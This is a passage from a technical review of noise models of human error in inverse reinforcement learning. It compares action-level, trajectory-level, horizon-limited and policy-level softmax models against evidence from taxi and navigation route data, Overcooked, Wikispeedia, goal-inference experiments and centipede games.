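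The proof is correct, but the objection stands because p may still differ from the real probabilities. Suppose the ring road is the driver's only route. Trains should delay her on about four of twenty mornings, but by luck they delay her on only two, and her trips average 12 minutes. The distribution p can match this average only by lowering the chance of a closed crossing from 20% to 10%. It does so with a reward of −0.08 per minute, as if she had avoided the trains on purpose.

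Adding the constraint that p must keep the real transition probabilities removes the problem. These probabilities then cancel in log p − log q, leaving only Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), whose average is the negative of the causal entropy. So minimizing Snoswell and colleagues' divergence with this constraint gives the maximum causal entropy model.

An earlier paper had already used nearly the same argument. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, called their 2008 treatment of chance approximate and presented an exact one. They too maximized entropy relative to the distribution that chance alone would produce, but their recursion takes an ordinary average over the next states, which implies that they held the transitions fixed. (The printed recursion averages Z(s′), where it needs log Z(s′) to agree with the deterministic model.)

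Snoswell and colleagues also found a mismatch between the 2008 formula and the algorithm published with it. The algorithm computes action probabilities from the formula but then moves the person forward with the real transition probabilities instead of the altered ones the formula requires. In the example with both the bridge and the ring road, the published algorithm gives the driver an average trip of 10.8 minutes, which is how long someone with those action probabilities would really take. An exact calculation from the formula gives 10.4 minutes, because practically none of the trips in its distribution meet a train.

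In Snoswell and colleagues' experiments, exact calculation led to better reward learning than the approximate algorithms did. This supports computing the model exactly once an analyst has chosen it, but it doesn't make the model suitable for modeling a person who has no control over the trains.

### Risk-taking in people

People aren't neutral about risk, so a model that makes them risk-seeking might still predict them well. Ranking actions by the expectation of exp(βR) is a special case of *expected utility*, the standard economic account of choice under risk, in which people maximize the average of some function of the outcome. A gambler could have exp(βR) as a utility function. We therefore need to check whether people seek risk in the way the model predicts.

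For *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between hypothetical gambles. Most respondents chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000, and most chose a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 over a sure 5. Trajectory-level noise predicts the second choice, and it predicts the first if β is high enough. But 80% of respondents also preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 3,200 on average, and 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The trajectory-level model can't predict either of these majorities with any positive β, because it always adds a bonus for risk, while people sought risk in some gambles and avoided it in others.

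These were single choices on paper. Movement offers a closer comparison, because it involves a long series of small corrections. Return to the driver who is x meters from the center of her lane, and let her make one correction u before a random gust with standard deviation σ moves the car sideways. Her cost is u² plus the square of her final distance from the center. The gust adds σ² to the expected cost of every correction, so the best correction is always half the distance back to the center, however strong the wind. Under action-level noise and the maximum causal entropy model, her corrections average x/2 toward the center. Under trajectory-level noise, they average

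x / (2 + 2βσ²).

With βσ² = 1, she corrects only a quarter of the distance, as if she were counting on the wind to blow her back.

Arne Nagengast, Daniel Braun and Daniel Wolpert tested people on a similar problem in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (2010). Participants steered a virtual ball toward a target while it drifted at random, and they lost points for steering effort and for missing the target. As with the gusts, the best risk-neutral strategy didn't depend on the amount of drift. But when the drift increased, participants changed their strategy in the direction that a risk-averse controller would. Trajectory-level noise predicts a change in the opposite direction.

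People aren't always cautious in motor tasks. Shih-Wei Wu, Mauricio Delgado and Laurence Maloney (2009) gave the same people ordinary lotteries and equivalent ones in which winning depended on hitting a target. The participants took more risks in the target-hitting lotteries. A plausible reason is confidence in their own aim, which is unrelated to β.

Researchers use *risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning* to infer both a person's cost function and their attitude to risk from behavior. In a simulated driving game, ten participants' styles ranged from roughly risk-neutral to very cautious. Models that allowed for caution predicted behavior better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible. However, the researchers designed their models to cover the range from neutrality to extreme caution, so the game was a poor test for risk-seeking.

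An analyst who wants to model a real attitude to risk can give it a separate parameter, α, and write

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/α) log E[exp(α V(s′))],

with β still controlling the softmax over actions. A positive α describes someone who seeks risk and a negative α someone who avoids it. As α approaches zero, the expression becomes the ordinary average, which gives the maximum causal entropy model. With β = 1, the person takes the gamble for +10 on 99.95% of occasions if α is 1, on 31% if α is close to zero, and on 13% if α is −1.

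Trajectory-level noise forces α to equal β, so the model predicts that people who choose more consistently are also more risk-seeking, and that nobody is risk-averse. None of the experiments above supports that link between consistency and risk-seeking. Letting α differ from β removes it, but a single fixed α still can't reproduce Kahneman and Tversky's results, because the same respondents would need a positive α for some gambles and a negative one for others. To estimate α and β separately, an analyst needs choices where the spread of outcomes changes but the averages don't, so that a change in behavior reflects the person's attitude to risk.

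## Evidence from drivers' route choices

The largest comparisons of the two noise models on human behavior use records of people driving. These studies treat road networks as deterministic, so attitudes to risk don't affect the results, and the models differ only in how they score the roads ahead. The models are still hard to tell apart, because an analyst who doesn't know what drivers want can often explain the same trips with either one by inferring a different reward.

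### What a test has to do

If the analyst may choose any reward, either model can fit the behavior in a single environment perfectly. Suppose a policy π gives every action some probability, in a task with no loops and no chance events. For trajectory-level noise, set

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s).

The return of a trajectory, multiplied by β, is then the log of its probability under π. So exp(βR) is that probability, Z is 1, and the model reproduces π exactly. For action-level noise, set

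r(s, a) = (1/β) [log π(a | s) − log π(a* | s)],

where a* is the most common action in s. That action earns zero and the others earn zero or less. Every state has an optimal value of zero, because the person could keep taking the most common action, so Q* equals r. Within each state, Q* differs from (1/β) log π by the same number for every action. The softmax ignores that number and gives back π.

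Suppose the driver takes the bridge on 70% of mornings and, once over it, goes straight on at the church nine times in ten. With β = 1, both of these rewards reproduce her behavior exactly:

| Move | How often she makes it | Reward under action-level noise | Reward under trajectory-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 70% | 0 | −0.36 |
| Ring road | 30% | −0.85 | −1.20 |
| Straight on at the church | 90% | 0 | −0.11 |
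| Market | 10% | −2.20 | −2.30 |

The trajectory-level reward subtracts an extra 0.11 if she takes either road out of the church. This cancels the bonus the model gives the bridge for having two roads beyond it.

The models can make different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose the city opens another road from the church to the station, and the driver likes it exactly as much as going straight on. Action-level noise predicts that she will still take the bridge on 70% of mornings, because the best continuation is no better than before. Trajectory-level noise predicts 82%, because the bridge now leads to more good routes.

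Restricting the reward can also make the models testable. Suppose the ring road takes 13 minutes and the analyst assumes that the driver cares only about time. Under action-level noise, her choices at the church imply β = 1.10 per minute, but her choices at home imply 0.28. Under trajectory-level noise, the values are 1.10 and 0.08. Neither model fits both sets of choices with a single β, so the analyst can reject both. But the assumed reward may be wrong instead. If the driver enjoys the view from the ring road, both models fit perfectly again once the reward includes a separate weight for the view.

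Drivers' route choices can help distinguish action-level from trajectory-level noise. The best routes through the same roads change with the destination, and analysts usually assume that drivers' preferences don't. The Shanghai taxi study *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* instead lets the reward for a turn depend on the destination, which may improve predictions. But if the reward can vary freely between destinations, each destination is a separate environment with an unrestricted reward, and either noise model can fit the data.

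### Taxi trips in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, and the researchers divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403.

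The reward had 22 features. Most counted the miles driven on roads of a given type, speed or number of lanes, and the others counted turns, from straight on to hard left. All drivers shared one set of weights. Given the start and destination of each test trip, the researchers compared each model's predicted route with the real one:

| Prediction | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
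|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, best route under the learned reward | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Trajectory-level | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum margin method searches for a reward under which the driver's own route scores clearly higher than the alternatives. The model with trajectory-level noise did best on every measure, and the researchers report that its advantages were statistically significant at the 1% level.

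The action-level model has two rows in the table because label bias can make a worse route the most probable one. Predicting the best route under the learned reward instead removes that effect from the prediction, but closes only 0.44 points of the 1.49-point gap in shared distance between the action-level and trajectory-level models. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in the rewards the two models learned.

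The log probabilities test the noise models more directly. If they are natural logarithms, trajectory-level noise gave the real routes, on a geometric average, about 2.9 times the probability that action-level noise did. Ziebart and colleagues describe these routes as training trips in one passage and as withheld trips in another. How strongly the result supports trajectory-level noise depends on which routes each model could choose from.

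The trajectory-level model was limited to a class of reasonably good routes, and Ziebart and colleagues don't say whether the action-level model was too. If it wasn't, some of its probability went to routes outside that class. About 65% of its probability going to those routes would be enough to explain the whole difference.

The log probabilities reported for the Pittsburgh method imply that the class typically held at least a hundred routes, although *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes the method as re-ranking a small set of candidates. The fitted model could always have treated every route in the class as equally likely by setting all its weights to zero. With five routes, this would have given a log probability of −1.6, well above the reported average of −6.85.

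The fitting procedure may also have favored trajectory-level noise. In a follow-up paper, Ziebart and colleagues note that fitting the action-level model is not a convex problem, unlike fitting the trajectory-level model, so a search can stop at weights that are only locally best. The action-level result could therefore reflect a failure to find the best weights, as well as a poor description of drivers.

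The reward may also have masked some of the trajectory-level model's faults. The researchers learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which lowers the score of routes made up of many short roads and so works against the model's bonus for junctions. On the bridge route with twenty junctions and β = 1, each junction raises the bridge's score by about 8 seconds, so a penalty of that size per junction would cancel the bonus exactly.

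Information about road conditions seems to matter more than the choice of noise model. When the researchers added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to their model, its predicted routes matched 82.6% of the real distance, and 61.0% of trips had a match of at least 90%. The fastest-route baseline scored almost the same as in the first study, so the two test sets were probably about equally hard.

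### A second look at the fitting algorithm

Snoswell and colleagues found that the 2008 formula and its published algorithm do not match. The mismatch makes the gradients approximate, which can lead the search toward the wrong weights. They tested its effect on FrozenLake, a small grid world where slippery ground often sends moves in an unintended direction. Policies based on the 2008 algorithm's rewards lost 634 points of value, summed over all starting states, compared with 55 for an exact algorithm.

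Their proof that the 2008 algorithm is inexact uses random transitions, so it doesn't show that the Pittsburgh result is wrong. But they also found large differences between the exact and 2008 algorithms on a deterministic map of Porto. They filtered over 1.7 million taxi records down to 19,359 and trained on 13,551 trips with 14 road features. The exact algorithm predicted the remaining trips best. The 2008 algorithm's routes matched roughly a tenth as much of the real distance as the exact algorithm's routes or the shortest routes did.

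This result is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh experiment, where the 2008 method comfortably beat the fastest route. One possible reason is that the method considered only a restricted class of routes in Pittsburgh, which kept out loops and long detours. The Porto experiment didn't include action-level noise, so it shows how much the fitting algorithm can matter but not which noise model describes drivers better.

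### A horizon between the two models

The Google Maps researchers worked with far more data. Their training runs used 110 million routes and their validation runs used 10 million, all from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation. They tested the two noise models and their own hybrid of them, which they call *receding horizon inverse planning*.

The method first uses a shortest-path search to find the value V₀(s) of the best route from every road segment s to the destination. It then repeats the soft backup H times, with β absorbed into the scale of the reward:

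Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + V_{h−1}(s′)

V_h(s) = log Σ exp Q_h(s, a).

The modeled driver chooses her next H moves by a softmax over Q_H, then follows the best route. To learn the reward, the method simulates this driver starting from every segment of a recorded trip. It compares the roads she uses when she chooses her own first move with the roads she uses when she starts with the real driver's move, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference.

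When H = 1, the backup adds the reward of one move to the value of the best route afterwards. This sum is Q*, so the noise is action-level. As H goes to infinity, the backup includes every continuation, and the noise becomes trajectory-level. When H = 0, the driver never errs, and the method reduces to maximum margin planning.

On the bridge route with twenty junctions, raising H gradually adds the bonus for having many ways through. With β = 1 per minute and a ring road that takes 13 minutes:

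| H | Junctions where every turn counts | Score of the bridge | Chance of taking the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −10 | 95.3% |
| 10 | The first nine | −8.9 | 98.4% |
| 21 or more | All twenty | −7.5 | 99.6% |

The Google researchers found that H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than trajectory-level noise. Ten steps cover only one to two minutes of an average drive in their data. The researchers suggest that people consider all the routes within some horizon and rely on approximations beyond it. A driver might well notice several ways around the next few blocks while thinking of the rest of the trip as "take the motorway".

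### How large the differences are

To compare the models, the researchers used trips in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Syracuse. They paired each noise model with four kinds of reward. The simplest was a weighted sum of road features. Another gave every possible turn in the network a weight of its own, a third used a neural network, and the largest added the neural network to the separate weights. The table gives the percentage of trips that each combination predicted exactly:

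| Vehicle and reward | Action-level | Trajectory-level | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, features | 45.24 | 45.21 | 45.52 |
| Driving, separate weights | 49.00 | 49.22 | 49.26 |
| Driving, neural network | 46.17 | 45.44 | 46.26 |
| Driving, largest reward | 49.88 | 50.07 | 50.30 |
| Two-wheelers, features | 49.33 | 49.14 | 49.43 |
| Two-wheelers, separate weights | 53.75 | 54.01 | 54.08 |
| Two-wheelers, neural network | 49.73 | 49.61 | 50.00 |
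| Two-wheelers, largest reward | 55.46 | 54.90 | 55.64 |

The hybrid came first in every row. Action-level noise did better than trajectory-level noise in five rows and worse in three, and the gap was never more than 0.73 points. Switching from the feature-based reward to the largest one had a much bigger effect, adding about 5 points for driving and 6 for two-wheelers.

A more flexible reward can correct errors in the map as well as represent preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The separate weights corrected this error by making the gated segment more attractive. They could also compensate for some of a noise model's errors, just as the penalty of 0.11 beyond the church cancelled the driver's bonus.

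The accuracy figures are also only an indirect test of the model of human error. A prediction counts as correct only if the best route under the learned reward matches the driven route exactly, so the noise model affects which reward is learned but not how a route is predicted from it. This measure suits a navigation app, which has to suggest a good route, but it doesn't test whether drivers' departures from the best route follow the assumed pattern.

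Even the hybrid's lead is uncertain. For the largest reward, the researchers tested it against the runner-up and report p-values of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers. They call both gains statistically significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. They note that their test is conservative because all the models predicted the same trips, but they also tried horizons of 2, 10 and 100, which gave the hybrid extra chances to do well.

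They didn't test whether the difference between action-level and trajectory-level noise was statistically significant. Applying the same formula to their figures gives a p-value of about 0.11 for driving, where trajectory-level noise did better, and about two in a million for two-wheelers, where action-level noise did better. The two-wheeler difference is too large to be explained by which trips were in the validation set. But the formula doesn't account for variation between training runs, and the trajectory-level model had trouble converging, so a poor run of that model could explain part of the difference.

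The probabilities of the real routes provide a more direct comparison. The researchers report the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better:

| Vehicle and reward | Action-level | Trajectory-level | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, features | 3.93 | 4.44 | 3.93 |
| Driving, largest reward | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Two-wheelers, features | 3.63 | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| Two-wheelers, largest reward | 2.69 | 2.92 | 2.66 |

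With the feature-based reward, the closest to the one in Pittsburgh, action-level noise did clearly better for both kinds of vehicle, which is the opposite of the Pittsburgh result. The restricted class of routes in the Pittsburgh model plausibly explains the difference, since it kept the model from assigning probability to loops and long detours. Google's trajectory-level model had no such restriction and could fit only rewards with penalties large enough to keep the sum over paths finite.

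The hybrid's success fits this explanation, because the hybrid stops counting alternatives after a few steps. The Yokohama study of pedestrians fits it too, since capping the number of steps improved predictions. All three results suggest that trajectory-level noise works better when the analyst limits the continuations the model includes. They don't show that drivers plan ten steps ahead, since a finite horizon also makes the model easier to fit.

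Google's way of compressing the map may have put action-level noise at a slight disadvantage. To save memory, the researchers split junctions with many exits into chains of smaller ones. They call this lossless, which is true for trajectory-level noise because the routes keep their rewards. Under action-level noise, however, splitting a junction can change the probabilities of its exits. If a junction has four equally good exits, and the split version offers two of them plus a link to the other two, the first two get a probability of a third each and the others a sixth each, instead of a quarter each. The effect was probably small, since the splitting added less than 1% to the number of nodes.

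The researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, much as Ziebart and colleagues had removed cyclic ones, but the models' predictions about serious errors differ most on these trips. The remaining drivers were all using navigation, so many may have been following a suggested route. Tran and colleagues warn that routes selected by a platform do not necessarily reveal the preferences of the wider population. Such routes may also reveal little about the mistakes people make without navigation.

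### Routes that overlap

Transport researchers, who use trajectory-level noise under the name recursive logit, worry instead about how it divides traffic between routes that overlap. Tran and colleagues explain that shared roads correlate the unobserved parts of the routes' utilities. For example, a driver with a private reason to avoid a bridge one morning will avoid every route across it. Routes over the bridge therefore compete mainly with one another, but a softmax over complete routes treats them as unrelated options.

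In older models, drivers choose from a list of complete routes, often with a correction for overlap between routes. But the Shanghai study cites evidence that the estimated preferences can change significantly depending on which routes are listed. Recursive logit needs no list, but it needs another way to handle overlap.

Nested recursive logit does this with a separate noise level μ(s) for each junction s, in the role of 1/β:

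V(s) = μ(s) log Σ exp([r(s, a) + V(s′)] / μ(s)).

Take the three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share a first stretch and then split at a fork. Let μ be 1 at A and m at the fork. The fork adds m log 2 to the value of the shared stretch, so the traveler takes that stretch with probability 2ᵐ / (2ᵐ + 1). The result depends on m:

| Noise at the fork (m) | Separate road | Each overlapping road |
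|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 25% |

The first row is trajectory-level noise, and the last row gives the same shares as action-level noise. In the middle row, the traveler treats the overlapping roads as similar but not identical. An analyst can estimate m from real trips instead of fixing it in advance. The last row matches action-level noise only because the roads are equally good. If one branch were slightly better, a traveler with m close to 0 would almost always take it, while a model with action-level noise would still predict mistakes at the fork.

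A value of m below 1 would show that the overlapping roads draw more traffic from each other than plain recursive logit predicts, but it would not identify the cause. Tran and colleagues list several sources of correlation that analysts can confuse, including shared roads and preferences that persist from one trip to the next. Suppose half the drivers always take the separate road out of habit, and the other half split equally between the two overlapping roads. Their combined traffic would match the last row, even though no individual driver chooses at random between the two directions at A.

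Data on repeated trips by the same people before and after a change to the network could help to separate these explanations. Suppose a city opened a second road alongside one of the overlapping ones. Under action-level noise, the separate road would keep its traffic, while under trajectory-level noise it would lose some. If habit explains route choices, most drivers would stay on their current routes, at least at first. Tran and colleagues find that evidence on responses to actual interventions is still limited.

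## Evidence from planning, games and shared tasks

An analyst using drivers' records has to infer both what people want and how they err. In a game, the rules or instructions largely determine what players want, so a bad prediction is stronger evidence against the noise model. Players also face the same choice many times, which lets researchers check whether their errors are independent.

### Mistakes that repeat

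Laidlaw and Dragan tested several models on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. They used other researchers' recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts, for about three minutes (roughly 1,200 time steps) per game. They measured how well each model predicted each player's next action from everything that had happened so far.

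In their own model, which applies the softmax to policies, a policy π has probability proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is its expected return. Suppose the driver has one of two habits at the church. Either she goes straight on 95% of the time, or she turns off through the market 95% of the time. With β = 1 per minute and the return of a single trip as J, the market habit starts with a probability of 14%. The prediction for the next morning then depends on what she has done so far:

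| Mornings observed, all through the market | Chance of the market next time, noise over policies | Chance under action-level or trajectory-level noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 94% | 12% |

Noise over policies has its own problem with long tasks. If J covers five mornings instead of one, the market habit takes 9 minutes longer than the other habit instead of 1.8, and its starting probability drops to about 0.01%. The model therefore makes a bad habit less likely the more often it applies, though real bad habits can survive years of repetition. Discounting limits this effect. With Laidlaw and Dragan's discount factor of 0.99, a loss that recurs at every step adds up to at most 100 times the loss from one step.

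In all three kitchens, trajectory-level noise predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. Noise over policies did nearly as well as *behavior cloning*, which trains a neural network to copy people's choices from recordings of other games. The policy model needed only the game's reward and the first part of the game in progress. Laidlaw and Dragan also show moments when a player returned to the same situation several times and made the same poor move each time. The policy model adapted to the player, while the trajectory-level model kept predicting the better move. Action-level noise would fail here too, because its predictions don't depend on the player's earlier moves either.

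The gap is probably smaller than this test makes it look. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing. A model that had no information about the reward, and adapted to each player starting from random policies, rivaled the best models on the full data, largely because it predicted that players would stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, this model did badly and trajectory-level noise did better than before, though still worse than noise over policies.

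Laidlaw and Dragan set 1/β to 0.1 because more noise brought the modeled players' return close to zero, rather than fitting it to people's behavior. With β = 0 the trajectory-level model is the same as random guessing, so if β had been fitted, the model could not have done worse than random guessing on the data used to fit it. The model's poor score therefore reflects overconfident predictions as well as a lack of memory.

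Still, the repeated errors are hard to explain as independent slips. They may occur because some situations are harder than others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives each state its own β, so that mistakes cluster where the task is difficult. This would explain why a player errs again in the same place, but not why she makes the same wrong move when several are equally bad. Lerner planned to compare this model with trajectory-level noise and noise over policies, using Overcooked data from 88 people, but didn't run the experiment.

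### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Some plans cover more than a single action but less than the whole task. Cundy and Filan's model of people playing Wikispeedia, the link-clicking game, puts noise in the choice of such plans. A modeled player chooses by softmax among single clicks and routines such as "go to the page on Europe", then carries out any routine it chooses with much less noise. Each click subtracts 1 from the player's reward, and reaching the target page adds 20.

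The best fit had about 150 routines, each leading to one of the pages that players visited most. The inverse temperature was 0.4 for choosing among routines and clicks and 3.0 for carrying out a routine. If two options differ by 1 unit of value, the player picks the better one 60% of the time at 0.4 and 95% at 3.0. Cundy and Filan fitted the 0.4 but fixed the 3.0, after finding that other high values gave similar results. They suggest that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

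Adding the routines halved the negative log-likelihood of the games. If the click-by-click model gave a typical game a probability of one in 10,000, the model with routines would give it about one in 100. This comparison used the same half of the data that supplied the popular pages, so it may overstate the larger model's advantage. On the other half, Cundy and Filan tested whether each model could distinguish a player's real target from a random page equally far from the player's current one. The click-by-click model was 62% accurate and the model with routines was 66% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier method that used hand-built features of the pages did better than both.

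The results suggest that players' errors are neither independent from click to click nor spread over the whole game, but there are other explanations. Both models compute values from the full network of links, which no player knows. Heading for a page on Europe or the United States is sensible for someone who can't see which links lie ahead, so the routines may partly reflect players' ignorance of the network. Cundy and Filan also excluded every game in which the player used the back button, because their description of the task doesn't record the previous page. Players use that button when they notice a mistake, so the test provides little evidence about how they correct errors.

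Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, also separate noise in the plan from noise in its execution. Their robot watches a person move objects and infers what the person was trying to achieve. A plan is a sequence of steps such as picking up a mug and placing it on a coaster, and an execution is the detailed movement. The model scores each plan by its *free energy*,

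F(plan) = −(1/β_exec) log E[exp(−β_exec × cost)],

where the average is over executions that a planning program proposes for that plan, and executions that fail count as zero. The person then chooses a plan with probability proportional to exp(−β_plan × F).

If the two inverse temperatures are equal, the normalizing factor for each plan's executions cancels the plan's weight, leaving one softmax over complete movements in which each movement's weight also includes how often the program proposes it. If β_exec is very high, F approaches the cost of the lowest-cost execution, so only each plan's best execution matters. Nested recursive logit similarly interpolates between sharing traffic over whole routes and counting only the best branch.

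Unlike nested logit, which adds up the weights of the ways to continue, the free energy averages them, so a plan gains nothing from having many executions unless a large share of them are good. In the example of the bridge route with twenty junctions, suppose both inverse temperatures are 1 per minute. If the planning program proposes executions by turning at random, the bridge scores −21.3, and the driver takes it instead of the 13-minute ring road on 0.02% of mornings. If the program always proposes the right turns, the bridge scores −10, and she takes it on 95% of mornings. With trajectory-level noise, the score was −7.5 and she took the bridge on 99.6%. The planning program is therefore part of the model of human error, though engineers normally choose it for speed.

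Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations that people gave by remote control. In simulated tasks that involved arranging objects on a table, the system behaved correctly in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 22% without the score for how rational the demonstration was. With a real robot arm, the system inferred the right task in three cases out of four. Removing the score removes both levels of noise at once, so the comparison is evidence that it helps to reason about what a sensible person would do, but it doesn't test whether two inverse temperatures describe people better than one.

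### Planners who stop searching early

All the models so far start from correct values and add noise to the choice. People may instead err because the values are too hard to work out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a planner who searches ahead for a limited time, follows the most promising partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

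She draws a random search budget, which limits how many situations she can consider. She explores them using a softmax that favors those with a low estimated total cost, which combines the cost so far with a rough guess at the distance left. When the budget runs out, she carries out the plan that leads to the last situation she considered. All the randomness is in the search, so she makes no further errors while following the plan.

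Bad moves therefore come in runs. Suppose someone makes five wrong moves in a row, each worth 2 less than the right move. Under action-level noise with β = 1, these are independent errors with a joint probability of about one in 42,000. But a planner who overlooked a locked door could make all five because of one bad plan, and would turn around when she reached the door.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built mazes in which an agent collects keys, opens doors and tries to reach one of three gems. Each key works only once, so a careless agent can lose the chance to reach its gem. Eight people watched ten recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed attempts, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The limited-search model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgment. Those of a learner that assumed action-level noise correlated at 0.51, even though the researchers gave it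 the full recordings in advance to help it compute values.

In one recording, the agent goes back for a second key, which it would need only for the blue gem. At that point, the human observers' inferences shifted to the blue gem, as did the limited-search model's. The action-level learner still favored the yellow gem, because action-level noise implies that people fairly often undo a move for no reason.

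This comparison probably understates how well action-level noise can do. The researchers gave the modeled agent a reward only at the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise parameter β of 1. If β is an inverse temperature and the goal is worth 1, an agent one step from the goal that chooses between stepping toward it and stepping away would step toward it only 55% of the time. A learner that expects such erratic behavior will draw weak conclusions from anything it sees. The simulations fit this explanation. In a task about spelling words with blocks, the action-level learner ranked the true word first in 96% of cases after three quarters of the moves, but gave it an average probability of only 45%. A higher β might have brought the learner's results somewhat closer to the human judgments.

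Like those in the earlier inverse-planning experiments, the judgments also show only how observers think others plan. To test the model on actual human planning, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recorded five people who each completed 30 attempts. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, the limited-search model identified the right goal in 79% of the maze attempts and 73% of the spelling attempts, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. This shows that the model can infer real players' goals, but not that it does so better than a softmax model, because they report no score for action-level noise on these recordings.

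Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, compared the two approaches on human behavior. They assume that a person runs a step-by-step planning procedure and stops after some number of steps, called the *inference budget*, which the learner estimates together with the person's goals. A chess player with a small budget makes systematic rather than random mistakes, because she falls every time for any trap that takes more steps to see than she looks ahead.

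Models with a budget matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on three tasks: inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill. This is useful evidence, because there would be no particular reason to expect that correlation if the budget only fit leftover errors. But β can also correlate with skill, since strong players choose good moves more consistently. A more distinctive prediction of the budget models is that a player's mistakes should depend on how far ahead she would have had to look to avoid them, even when the stakes are equal.

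### Noise over moves or over strategies

Economists have long distinguished noise in single moves from noise in complete plans. In the agent form of quantal response equilibrium, which corresponds to self-aware action-level noise, each player applies a separate softmax at each move. In the normal form, each player applies a single softmax to complete strategies. A strategy specifies a move for every situation the player might face, so the normal form is close to noise over policies.

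The two forms make different predictions in the *centipede game*. Two players take turns choosing to stop or pass. Whoever stops gets the larger share of a pot, and in many versions each pass makes the pot bigger. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes a version in which the first player can stop immediately and receive 1 while the other gets 0. If she passes and the second player stops, they get 0.8 and 1.8. Each further pass adds 0.8 to the larger and the smaller share and switches who can claim the larger one. After six passes the game ends with 5.8 for the first player and 4.8 for the second.

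With perfect play, the first player stops immediately. At the last stage, the second player gets 5 by stopping and 4.8 by passing, so they would stop. Knowing this, the first player would stop one stage earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier stage. Real players usually pass for a while. Noise can make passing worthwhile, because a player can gain by passing if they expect the other to pass by mistake, or to pass because they also expect mistakes.

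How much they pass depends on what the softmax applies to. Each player makes up to three moves. Written out in full, she has eight strategies, because she can plan to stop or pass at each of them. But once she has stopped, her later plans make no difference, so only four *reduced* strategies lead to different outcomes: stop at her first, second or third move, or never. Solving the equilibrium conditions with β = 1 gives:

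| What the softmax applies to | First player stops at once | Game over by the third stage |
|---|---|---|
| Each move | 9% | 39% |
| Four reduced strategies | 2% | 16% |
| Eight full strategies | 16% | 55% |

Four of the eight full strategies begin by stopping, and the softmax treats each of them as a separate option, which is the same problem with close copies that Debreu raised.

Hu and colleagues had participants play each of six versions of the game in three ways: move by move, by choosing one of the four reduced strategies in advance, and by filling in a decision for all three moves in advance. Standard game theory predicts the same behavior each time, but people stopped later in all six versions when they chose among the reduced strategies. In five of the six, the researchers found no significant difference between playing move by move and filling in all three decisions.

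Noise over the listed options would produce the first result. A player choosing entirely at random stops at her first opportunity half the time when she sees two buttons, and a quarter of the time when she sees four plans. The second result suggests that people who filled in the full plan still made three separate decisions, because under a softmax over the eight combinations they would have stopped earlier than in move-by-move play (unless β also changed). So in this game, what counts as one noisy choice seems to depend on how the experimenter presents the task.

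A *cognitive hierarchy* model, which the researchers designed the experiment around, offers an alternative to noise as the explanation. In this model, some players move at random and the others reason to different depths, each believing that everyone else reasons less deeply. In a pilot with 16 participants, the best-fitting version implied that about 29% of players choose at random. The others respond to these players, so anything that makes random players stop later makes everyone stop later. A version with added softmax noise fitted the main data better than the agent form of quantal response equilibrium did. The agent form assumes that players know how often they and others err, and the hierarchy model drops the assumption about others. The experiment therefore casts doubt on whether people have accurate beliefs about others' errors, but it doesn't show how well they foresee their own.

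The evidence from other experiments is mixed. By Hu and colleagues' account, a 2020 experiment by García-Pola and colleagues found that people stopped earlier when they played move by move than when they chose a plan in advance in three of four centipede games. The hierarchy model predicts no difference in the fourth. An earlier study by Kawagoe and Takizawa found no difference, possibly because the same people played the same game both ways in quick succession. A 2011 survey of 29 comparisons across many kinds of game found that the method of play had a clear effect in four, no effect in 16 and mixed results in nine. Whether people see each move or the whole plan as one choice may matter most in games like the centipede, where stopping early makes the rest of the plan irrelevant.

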